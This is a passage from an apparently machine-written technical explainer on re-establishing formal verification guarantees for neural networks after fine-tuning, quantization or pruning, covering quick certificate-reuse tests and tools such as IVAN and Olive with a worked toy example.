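# Re-establishing guarantees after a learned component changes

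## What a guarantee about a neural network says, and how a change can void it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive, not just on those tested. Engineers have applied it to hardware and conventional software for decades. Applying it to neural networks is more recent, and is awkward because the people who run them keep changing them. A neural network inside a larger system is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for altering one after deployment. Developers quantize it (store its numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster), prune it (delete connections that contribute little), fine-tune it (train it further, usually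 on newer or narrower data), repair it on inputs where it failed, or adapt it to a new task. Each of these changes produces a different network, which the old proof does not cover.

A proof about a neural network applies to specific weights and biases. A network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f; the layer turns its input x into f(Ax + b). The activation function that matters here is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed once it ends. The network is then a formula about which one can prove theorems. Fine-tuning changes the weights and biases, so the old theorem is about a formula that is no longer in use.

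A theorem about a network also needs a specification, which is a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet on all of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the field's annual contest, in which a tool receives a network file, a specification file and a time limit. A proof applies only to that pair of files, so if either one is edited, whether the network meets the specification is, at least formally, an open question again.

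### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(−x)

y = 1.5 − a·h1 − b·h2, with a = b = 1

The specification is that y ≥ 0 for every x from −1 to 1. That range contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove it. A verifier, the program that tries to prove the specification, uses bounds instead. If x is between −1 and 1, then h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 1. Setting both to 1, the worst case, gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

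That bound is true but too loose to be useful. The output could reach −0.5 only if h1 and h2 were both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Ugare and colleagues call a counterexample like this "spurious" because it exists in the verifier's approximation of the problem but matches no real input.

So the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. When x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so the specification holds. Its margin, the proved distance between the worst output and the point where the specification would fail, is 0.5.

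This procedure is called branch and bound. It computes a bound and, where the bound is too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Nearly all serious verifiers now use some version of it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier methods that had looked quite different were special cases of it.

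A certificate is the recorded result of a proof, along with whatever someone would need to check or reuse it. Here it would contain the values of a and b, the specification, the split at x = 0 and the two bounds of 0.5. Documenting a violation takes only one input that breaks the specification, since anyone can run it through the network.

Now suppose fine-tuning moves a from 1 to 1.2. The recorded bound for the right half is wrong, because the output there is now 1.5 − 1.2x. But the same split is still enough to prove the specification. The right half gives y ≥ 0.3 and the left half still gives y ≥ 0.5, so the specification holds with its margin reduced to 0.3.

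Suppose more training raises a to 1.6. The output at x = 1 is then −0.1, so the specification no longer holds. It fails for inputs above 0.9375, about 3% of the range, so a tester who tried twenty random inputs would more often than not find nothing wrong. Both updates look alike, since each raises one weight slightly, and both formally void the old certificate. Telling the harmless update from the harmful one requires analyzing the new weights.

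The example also shows the two properties that people want from a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false specification, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound, but they are incomplete because they could not decide the case a = 1, although the specification was true. Splitting makes the method complete. In the previous year's contest report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers claim both properties for ReLU networks, provided the tool has "enough time". The next part explains why that condition is important. By contrast, Ladner and colleagues list an entrant, SobolBox, that estimates the range of outputs from well-spread sample inputs. Its developer classes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

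Even a sound method usually proves something about exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules because of this problem. In earlier editions, one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it with an input that counted as a counterexample only because of a small numerical tolerance, and both results could in principle be accepted as correct. The organisers now check each claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network, though they concede that borderline cases may still depend on that choice. Rounding is a practical concern when a property holds by a margin of 0.000001, but not when the margin is 0.5.

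### Why the number of cases doubles

Over the input range from −1 to 1, the input to each hidden unit in the example can be positive or negative, which makes each unit an unstable ReLU. The verifier can treat a ReLU exactly if its input keeps one sign over the whole input set, because the unit is linear there. An unstable ReLU has a kink, so the verifier may have to split the problem into separate cases for positive and negative inputs to that unit.

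Each split has two outcomes, so n unstable units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The small network has only two combinations instead of four because x and −x cannot both be positive. Within any one combination, every unit is linear and the problem is easy, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. The networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had 300 ReLUs each, where the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, linear problems.

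Verification is practical because verifiers rarely need to check more than a small fraction of these combinations. Better bounds reduce the number greatly. Intervals treat h1 and h2 as independent. A common sharper method encloses the graph of each ReLU in a triangle, so that the bounds on each unit depend on its input. In the small network, this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2, so h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5 without any splitting. On bigger networks the triangle bounds are also too loose and the verifier has to split, though usually not for long. Ugare and colleagues work through a network with four ReLUs and sixteen combinations in which the search finishes after five cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds fixed the state of all the others.

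However, no heuristic can make verification fast on every network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that leads to a given set of outputs is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy them all. Each variable becomes a network input, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a few units that compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the clause's three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these results, and some input makes it equal the number of clauses exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem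 quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

The original proof had a gap. Network inputs are real numbers, and the extra units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, closed the gap with units that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. These use the two opposed ReLUs of the small network, shifted by a half. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing which units are on and which are off. In the worst case, a network is as hard to verify after fine-tuning as it was before, even if the earlier version has already been verified.

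### Two specifications from practice

For most tasks given to neural networks, nobody can write down what a correct answer is. Bollig points out that it would be extremely hard to define with mathematical precision which images show a dog, and that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify properties that they can write down.

The most common guarantee is robustness around one input. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every other input that differs from it by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image, this means the label must not change when each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker, independently of the rest. The guarantee covers one image, so a developer who cares about a hundred images needs a hundred proofs, and it does not establish that the original label was right.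 The time a proof takes also depends heavily on δ. Katz and colleagues tried five values of δ around each of five points on a network for aircraft. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

That network belonged to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the field's standard test case. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks covers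 one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

Here a specification can describe a situation that a pilot would recognise. One of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. They proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Checking another property took about 110 hours, and the verifier still timed out on four networks. Verifiers have improved since, and the 2026 contest allowed six hours in total for its 186 ACAS Xu problems, but these networks have only 13,000 parameters each, which is very small by current standards.

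When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which it advised neither, in disagreement with the lookup table, and wrote that retraining would address the fault. The faulty network was also one of the 42 with a proof about the intruder dead ahead. Retraining it is sensible, but doing so voids that proof.

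### Four kinds of change

Retraining changes a network's weights but leaves everything else in place, including its units. An instruction like "split on the sign of the input to h1" therefore still makes sense for the new network, so a verifier can reuse an old search tree. The difficulty is how widely the weights change. Ugare and colleagues observe that most updates to a network shift weights across one or many layers, while an edit to a program tends to touch a small part of it.

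A change of architecture adds, removes or rewires units. If the small network gains a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x − 0.5), the old proof has no entry for it. The split at x = 0 also no longer fixes the sign of every unit's input, because the input to h3 can still take either sign on the right half.

A change in the input range can void a guarantee even if the network stays the same. If the range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], the old proof still holds. If it grows to [−2, 2], the guarantee fails, because x = 2 gives y = −0.5. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for the shrinking case in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They describe a query by its allowed inputs and its forbidden outputs. If both sets stay the same or shrink, every on-off combination that the verifier has already ruled out stays ruled out. Reusing those combinations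 made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their theorem assumes a single fixed network, so it does not apply after fine-tuning.

Finally, people revise the specification. With a proved margin of 0.5, a stricter requirement of y ≥ 0.4 follows from the existing proof, while y ≥ 0.6 is false. Sometimes people loosen a requirement because it was a mistake. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is far away and slow, and the property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which the specification had not allowed for.

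These changes tend to arrive together. A team that fine-tunes on data from a new camera probably wants the guarantee to hold for what the new camera sees. Weight changes are still the ones that recur with every update, and most of the methods below address them:

- The cheapest thing to try is checking whether the old proof still goes through with the new weights.
- Where it does not, the verifier can run again with the old search as its starting point.
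- It is also possible to bound how far the new network's outputs can stray from the old network's, and let the old margin absorb the difference.
- Developers can restrict an update to weight settings that they have already proved safe, or adjust the weights afterwards until the specification holds.
- They can train the network from the outset in a way that makes it, and with luck its successors, easier to verify.
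- For conventional software, engineers can prove that the edited program agrees with its predecessor or introduces no new violations.
- If they wrote the original proof in a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted kernel checks every step, they can repair the proof to fit the new code.
- Or they can leave the changing component unverified and supervise it while it runs, as in a Simplex design, where a trusted controller takes over before the unverified one can do harm.

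## Checking whether the old proof still covers the new weights

Before running a verifier again, it makes sense to check whether the old certificate still covers the new weights. Several tests can do this with a fraction of the computation a new proof would take. They all rely on slack. The old proof usually showed more than the specification required, and a small change to the weights may use up only part of that excess.

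### When only the last layer changes

The simplest test is for networks in which only the last layer has changed, which is common when developers adapt an existing network to a related task. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old case split still settles the specification if

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

E is the matrix of changes to the last layer's weights, and ‖E‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The specification requires a weighted sum of the outputs to be at least 0. C is the vector of those weights, and ‖C‖ is its length. LB is the lowest value that the verifier's bounds allow for that sum across all the cases in the old split, so for a proved specification it is the margin. η is the greatest length that the bounds allow for the vector of values entering the last layer.

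The earlier layers are unchanged, so the last layer receives the same vector h and its outputs shift by E·h. Since h has length at most η, the shift has length at most ‖E‖·η, and a ReLU at the end cannot enlarge it. The weighted sum therefore falls by at most ‖C‖·‖E‖·η. If that is no more than the margin, the sum stays at or above 0.

In the small network from the previous section, LB is 0.5. The specification concerns only y, so ‖C‖ is 1. On each side of the split, one hidden unit outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so η is also 1. The test therefore covers any change up to 0.5. Raising a from 1 to 1.2 passes, so there is no need to run the verifier. Raising a from 1 to 1.6 is a change of 0.6, which rightly fails.

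But suppose a and b both rise to 1.4. The norm of the change is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, so the test fails again, although the output never drops below 0.1. The norm combines the two changes, but they cannot both lower the output at the same input, because h1 and h2 are never positive together. Lowering a to 0.4 also fails the test, even though it can only raise the output.

The test also gets stricter as networks get wider. Suppose 256 units with values up to 1 feed the last layer, and the specification is that one of ten labels outscores another. Then η can be as high as 16 and ‖C‖ is √2, so a margin of 0.5 allows a total change of about 0.022, or roughly 0.0004 per weight if the change is spread evenly over the layer.

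Developers have to measure the change from the version they verified, which may not be the latest one. Three successive increases of 0.2 each look harmless, but together they raise *a* from 1.0 to 1.6.

The theorem assumes that the last layer's biases and all earlier layers stay fixed. Ugare and colleagues leave wider changes to future work. These are harder to bound because later layers can amplify a change in an early one.

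### Proving a range of weights in advance

One way to allow for changes in every layer is to verify many networks at once. Wei and Liu (2021) do this in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* for networks that keep learning while in use, such as one that adapts to how a particular person moves. They replace each weight with an interval and compute output bounds for the resulting "interval neural network". If those bounds meet the specification, so does every network whose weights all lie inside the intervals. After an update, one only has to check that each new weight is still within its interval.

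The small network has four weights: 1 and −1 going into the hidden units, and a and b coming out. If each weight changes by at most 0.2 in either direction, then h1 and a are each at most 1.2 on the right half, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1.44 = 0.06. The left half gives the same bound. This single proof covers every combination of changes within those limits, in both layers.

If the limit is 0.25 instead, the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5625 = −0.0625 and the proof fails for the whole range, including updates that would have been fine, such as raising a alone to 1.25. The main difficulty in choosing a tolerance is that wider intervals cover more future versions but loosen the bound, and past some width the proof fails. Wei and Liu found a good balance with intervals about five times as wide as the largest change in a single update.

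When the weights leave the intervals, the system builds new ones around the current weights. It can do so in the background while the old ones are still valid. Wei and Liu calculate how many parallel processes this takes, on the assumption that the weights never move faster than a known rate. (Developers can also use a proved range to restrict training itself, which a later section covers.)

Wei and Liu add two ways to save time on updates that the intervals do not cover. Their base verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the input range into pieces. The bound computations needed for this splitting took up to 99.4% of the running time in their experiment, so after an update they keep the old pieces and recompute only the bounds on each. For updates that change only the last layer, they also store the range of values entering that layer and start the calculation there.

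They tested this on a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the previous three. It had four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer. The specification required predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within a reasonable range. The network took a small training step at each of 100 time steps, and the verifier ran after each one. Verification from scratch took 11.55 seconds on average. Keeping the old pieces cut this to 3.9 seconds, and adding interval networks reduced it to 0.43. When training changed only the last layer, all three methods together took 0.12 seconds, compared with 11.4 from scratch. On an image classifier, the old pieces and the intervals together cut the time from about 75 seconds to 8.

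These are large savings, but on the motion network the verifier did not prove the specification for the full input range. Wei and Liu report coverage, the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a piece the verifier has proved. Coverage was about 94% when verifying from scratch and 93% with the intervals. The intervals therefore reduced precision very little, but around 6% of the range had no proof even when verifying from scratch. An engineer who needs the specification to hold on every input would still have to check the unproved part.

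### Checking one layer at a time

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from the state abstractions recorded in a layer-by-layer proof, which are sets of possible values, one for each layer. The first set contains everything that the first layer can output. Each later layer maps the previous layer's set into its own, and the last set contains only safe outputs.

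After fine-tuning, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps the old set at its input into the old set at its output. If every layer passes, the specification holds for the new network. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If a layer fails, the verifier can check it together with one or more adjacent layers, dropping the sets between them, but this takes more computation.

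For the small network, the certificate could record the triangle bound h1 + h2 ≤ 1. If a rises to 1.2, the first layer is unchanged and the last layer gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so both checks pass. If instead the weight into h1 rises from 1 to 1.1, h1 reaches 1.1 at x = 1, which is outside the recorded set. The first-layer check fails, although the output never drops below 0.4.

The new first layer would have passed under a looser certificate that recorded only h1 + h2 ≤ 1.2, which is still enough to prove y ≥ 0.3 for the original network. But the looser bound allows less change in the last layer, because a can rise only to 1.25 before that layer's check fails, instead of 1.5. Whoever chooses the bound therefore has to decide in advance which layers are likely to change.

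Cheng and Yan also reuse what they call network abstractions. An abstraction is a structurally simpler network whose outputs, over the given inputs, include every output the real network can produce. The old proof is about the abstraction, so it also applies to the fine-tuned network if that network reduces to the same abstraction.

### When the input range grows

Cheng and Yan work on automated driving, where the input range tends to grow along with the training data. A monitor on the vehicle flags images unlike any in the original range, and engineers extend the specification to include them. If the wider range of inputs still lands inside the old layer set after two layers, the rest of the proof holds without being rechecked.

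In one worked example, a network takes two inputs between −1 and 1, and the old proof uses an interval method to bound a unit in the second hidden layer by 12. When the upper limit of both inputs rises to 1.1, the same method gives 12.4, which exceeds the old bound. An exact solver, applied only to the first two hidden layers, finds that the unit never exceeds 6.2. The old bound was loose enough to still hold for the larger input range.

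A second test for larger input ranges uses a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most ℓ times that distance. If every new input lies within a distance κ of an old one, the outputs can leave their old range by at most ℓκ. The small network has ℓ = 1, so widening its input range from [−1, 1] to [−1.2, 1.2] lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.3 at worst. Widening it to [−2, 2] could lower the bound by 1, which is more than the margin.

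The Lipschitz test takes almost no computation once ℓ is known, but ℓ belongs to one set of weights, so fine-tuning makes it out of date. ℓ also tends to be larger for bigger networks. Wei and Liu use a similar test and found that it helped less on deeper and wider networks. They could not use it in their experiment with a gradually darkening image, because the test needs a previously proved margin and the classifier violated the specification on some pieces.

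Cheng and Yan tested the overall approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that uses a camera to follow a lane. They report that re-establishing the property took as little as 0.16% of the original verification time. This is the best case, so it gives little idea of how long the process would take after a typical update.

### Templates shared between proofs

The methods so far reuse one proof for one specification. But robustness often takes many proofs about the same image. Suppose an attacker can change any 2-by-2 patch of a handwritten digit. There are 729 places to put the patch, and each gives a separate set of inputs to verify. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) proposed sharing the later parts of such proofs. Its method builds a template, which is a region of values at a middle layer from which the verifier has proved that the network always reaches a safe output.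 If all the values a set of inputs can produce at that layer fall inside the region, that set needs no further analysis.

That method reused templates within a single network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, moved them from a network to its quantized and pruned versions with a tool called FANC. It builds a template by growing a region around the image's values at the middle layer for as long as the specification still holds. For each new version, it then goes through these steps:

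1. It runs the original image through both networks and compares the values at the middle layer. Where they differ most, it widens the template slightly.
2. It checks that the adjusted template still leads to safe outputs in the new network. This takes one pass through the later layers.
3. It follows each set of inputs as far as the middle layer. If the set lands inside the template, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier carries on to the output as usual.

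Because of the last step, FANC proves as many specifications as the verifier it builds on. The speedup depends on how many sets of inputs fall inside a template and how early in the network the template sits. In tests on four architectures trained to recognise handwritten digits or small photographs, the median speedup over the baseline was 1.55x on quantized networks (maximum 4.1x) and 1.48x on pruned networks (maximum 2.8x).

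Those medians are modest, and building templates takes time too. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses how to distribute templates across the layers and uses none where they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing template method, apparently in part because it skips unhelpful templates.

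### What a failed test means

Passing any of these tests proves that the new version meets the specification, provided that the old proof and the test itself are sound. A network that fails a test may or may not meet the specification. For example, the last-layer test fails both at a = 1.6, where the network violates the specification, and at a = 0.4, where it satisfies it comfortably.

A failed test is therefore no reason to reject an update, but it means the new version has no guarantee yet. If the network is already controlling something, it should not act on its new weights until the guarantee has been proved again. Wei and Liu require a proof at every time step before anything else uses the network's output. Trying another quick test may help, since each one loses precision in a different place. For instance, when a and b both rise to 1.4, the last-layer test fails but the layer-by-layer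 check passes, because h1 + h2 ≤ 1 still gives y ≥ 0.1. If none passes, the verifier has to compute new bounds and perhaps search for new splits, though it can start from the old case split.

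## Re-verifying the new network by reusing the old search

When no quick test covers the new weights, the verifier has to compute new bounds, but it may not have to repeat the whole search. Much of the work in branch and bound goes into finding a set of cases that are each narrow enough to prove. If the new network behaves much like the old one, roughly the same cases should work again. Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN on this idea. It runs on top of an existing branch-and-bound verifier and, unlike most of the tests in the previous section, is complete.

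### Starting from the old cases

IVAN records the old search as a "specification tree" whose root is the original problem. Each time the verifier splits a problem on a ReLU, the tree gains two branches, one where the unit's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The leaves are the cases that the verifier proved. Every other node is a problem for which the bound was too loose to prove it.

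For the small network from the first section, the tree has three nodes. The root has a bound of −0.5, and the two leaves, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, each have a bound of 0.5. The tree's structure refers only to units and the signs of their inputs, so it makes sense for any network with the same architecture.

The simplest way to reuse the tree is to begin the new search at the old leaves. After *a* rises from 1 to 1.2, the verifier bounds the two leaves, gets 0.3 and 0.5, and stops. It skips the root, where the new bound of −0.7 would have proved nothing. If the bound on some leaf is too loose, the verifier splits that leaf further and carries on as usual.

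A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so skipping the internal ones saves slightly less than half of the bounding calls if a fresh search would build the same tree. Ugare and colleagues prove that it would for changes that pass their last-layer test.

But starting from the old leaves can waste time. Suppose *a* and *b* both fall to 0.7. The bound at the root is now 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.1, so a search from scratch would finish after one call, while a search that starts at the leaves needs two. The waste is larger if the old network was difficult to verify and left a tree with hundreds of leaves.

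### Finding out which splits were useful

Before each split, a verifier has to guess which unit to split on. It uses a heuristic that gives every unstable unit a score, and it picks the unit with the highest one. These guesses are often poor. After a search has finished, though, the tree contains the bounds before and after each split, so IVAN can calculate how much each one helped:

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n))

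Here LB(n) is the lower bound at node n, and n₁ and n₂ are the two cases from splitting n on unit r. The formula takes the smaller of the two gains because the verifier has to prove both cases. A split that makes one case easy but leaves the other as hard as the original problem makes little progress. In the small network, the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5 in both cases, so the improvement is 1.

IVAN averages this improvement over every node at which the old search split on r. The average, H_obs(r), then adjusts the usual heuristic score H:

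new score = α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ)

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the original heuristic keeps. Units move up the ranking if their splits improved the bound on average by more than a second setting, θ, and move down otherwise.

A certificate meant for reuse should therefore include the bounds that failed. The one described earlier for the small network contained only the two successful bounds of 0.5. IVAN would also need the −0.5 at the root to measure how much the split improved the bound.

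### Removing the poor splits

Reusing the leaves is hard to combine with re-ranking the units. The old tree already contains the old splits in the old order, so if the verifier starts from that tree's leaves, a better ranking may have no effect. To address this, IVAN deletes the splits that improved the bound by no more than θ before the new search begins.

When IVAN deletes a split, two subtrees remain, but only one can take the split's place. IVAN keeps the subtree from the side where the bound changed less and discards the other. That side was more like the undivided problem, so the splits that worked there are more likely to work on the whole problem.

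Ugare and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, four ReLUs, and a specification that the output plus 14 is never negative. For the original network, the bound at the root is −7, so the verifier has to split, and it starts with the first ReLU. It finishes with five leaves and four internal nodes. The updated network has the same architecture but different weights, and a search from scratch builds the same tree for it. The work needed to verify the updated network depends on what the verifier starts with:

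| Method | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Search from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start from the root with the new ranking | 5 | 2 |
| Start from the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

The split on the first ReLU had helped least, so IVAN deletes it. This also removes one of the two subtrees below it, along with that subtree's two leaves. The remaining tree has three leaves, and the verifier proves the specification on each of them without splitting again.

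### Why the result is still a proof

IVAN can safely delete parts of an old proof because it uses the tree only as a list of cases to check. Each split divides the inputs by whether a unit receives a number that is at least 0 or a negative one. Every input belongs to one of the two branches, whatever the weights are, so the leaves cover the whole input set for the new network as well as the old one. Pruning preserves this coverage because it removes a split as a whole, never just one of its branches.

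Whether the specification holds on a leaf depends on the weights, so the verifier must bound every leaf again. The inputs in a leaf may also change. If training changes the first unit of the small network to h1 = ReLU(x − 0.2), the case in which the unit's input is negative grows from x < 0 to x < 0.2. The two cases together still cover the input range, but the old bounds were computed for different sets of inputs.

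If a new bound is too loose, the verifier keeps splitting until it has either a proof or a real counterexample. It never splits on the same unit twice along one branch, so the search must eventually end. A badly chosen tree can slow the search, but it cannot cause the verifier to accept a false specification, so IVAN can use rough heuristics to decide what to keep.

### How much time it saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 units. They rounded the weights of each network to 16-bit or 8-bit integers and verified robustness around individual images. In a stress test, they also changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speedup over running the same verifier from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

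| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43x | 2.02x | 1.65x | 1.57x | 0.87x |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09x | 1.71x | 1.97x | 0.57x | 0.57x |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52x | 1.78x | 1.29x | 1.09x | 0.69x |
| Photographs, wider | 1.87x | 1.53x | 1.42x | 1.08x | 0.96x |
| Photographs, deeper | 3.21x | 1.25x | 1.32x | 1.06x | 1.05x |

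The paper reports a mean speedup of 2.4x for these classifiers. The geometric mean of the ten quantization results in the table is slightly lower, about 2.2x. Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and it gave a larger speedup on all five networks.

For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the reported mean speedup is 3.8x. The base verifier for these networks splits the input range instead of the ReLUs, and IVAN reuses those splits in the same way. Measured by total running time, the speedup was 9.5x at 16 bits and 3.1x at 8 bits. Total time gives more weight to the problems that take longest, where IVAN also helps most. In the 16-bit test, the problems with more than a few cases took 305 seconds from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN.

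The largest speedup was 43x, on a robustness problem for the fully connected digit network at 16 bits. The search from scratch took 75.54 seconds. After pruning cut the old tree from 345 nodes to 28, the verifier had to bound only the 14 leaves and finished in 1.73 seconds. But for 83 of the 100 problems on that network, the speedup was below 1.2x. These were easy problems with small trees, so there was little time to save, and storing the tree made some of them slightly slower. They hardly affect the total, since all 83 together took about 16 seconds.

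The faster search also solved a few problems on which the base verifier had run out of time. Across the ten quantization tests, the base verifier failed to settle 108 of 768 problems within its time limit, and IVAN settled 13 of those. Ugare and colleagues found no case where the base verifier proved a property in time and IVAN did not.

They also tested the parts of IVAN separately. Re-ranking the splits beat reusing the leaves in nine of the ten tests. Reusing the leaves alone was sometimes slower than searching from scratch, running at 0.75 times the speed on the wider photograph network at 8 bits. The full method was faster than either part in nine of the ten tests. Knowing which splits worked seems more useful than keeping the exact list of cases.

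This knowledge has to come from the search itself. Commercial optimization solvers have a "warm start" option that begins from an earlier solution, but when Ugare and colleagues tried it with Gurobi, one such solver, the speedup was insignificant.

IVAN's speedup also depends on its two settings, α and θ, which Ugare and colleagues chose with an automatic tuning program. On the digit network at 16 bits, re-ranking gave no speedup when θ was 0, although the full method still reached about 2.5x. A team that re-verifies every version would have to choose the settings before seeing the next update.

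### Larger changes and fine-tuning

The random changes in the last three columns of the table were a deliberate stress test. At 2%, IVAN was faster than a fresh search on every network, by roughly as much as with 8-bit rounding. At 5%, it took almost twice as long as a fresh search on one network and was less than 10% faster on three others. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks. After changes that large, the old tree no longer resembles the one needed to verify the new network, so reusing it produces unhelpful splits.

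Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test is harsher than practical updates, because quantization, pruning and fine-tuning often concentrate their changes in particular layers. This is plausible for quantization, which they tested, but harder to accept for fine-tuning in general. The size of the change from fine-tuning depends on the length of training, the step size and how different the new data is, and a long run might move the weights by much more than 10%.

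The IVAN paper gives fine-tuning as one reason for building the tool, but does not test it on fine-tuned networks. Wei and Liu verified a network after real training steps, but these were small individual steps, and their verifier left part of the input range unproved. Neither experiment measures how much time a complete incremental verifier would save after an ordinary fine-tuning run, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

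A developer can run two searches in parallel, one from the old tree and one from scratch, and stop when either finishes. This uses up to twice the computing power but avoids a long delay when the old tree is misleading. Over a few updates, the developer would also learn whether reuse is worthwhile for that network.

### Checking the likeliest failures first

The verifier has to prove every leaf to prove a specification, but it needs only one counterexample to disprove it. If an update has broken the guarantee, the verifier should therefore look first in the cases where a violation is most likely. IVAN determines which old cases to recheck but does not rank them by how likely they are to contain a violation.

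*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this ordering with a tool called Olive. Olive uses the old search to rank the cases by "counterexample potentiality", an estimate of how likely each case is to contain a violation.

The same idea works for a single network with no earlier proof. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) apply it to ordinary branch and bound, ranking cases by two quantities. The first is the number of splits that led to the case, because more splits leave less approximation in the bounds, which makes an apparent counterexample more likely to be real. The second is the bound itself, because a lower bound suggests that the case is closer to a violation.

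Suppose the last verified version of the small network had *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, with bounds of 0.3 on the right half and 0.5 on the left. Both cases are one split deep, so the right half ranks first because its bound is smaller. If the next update raises *a* to 1.6, the verifier starts there, finds that x = 1 gives −0.1, and stops after one call without checking the left half.

The ranking can also be wrong. If the update had raised *b* to 1.6 instead, the violation would have been on the left, and checking the right half first would have wasted a call. Olive therefore has a greedy variant, which always takes the case that looks most suspicious, and a balanced variant, which sometimes tries other cases because the old search may be a poor guide to the new network.

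On a small example from the tool's demonstration page, *Network and specification*, ordinary branch and bound needs six bounding calls and IVAN needs three. Greedy Olive finds the counterexample on its first attempt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the two variants on 1,445 problems from 15 networks that classify digits or small photographs. Olive had a clear advantage on problems that contained counterexamples and performed about as well as IVAN when the specification held. The similar performance is expected, because reordering the cases cannot reduce their number when all of them need a proof. Olive is most useful to a team whose updates often break the specification, because it can reject a bad version sooner.

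### Rechecking the old contradictions

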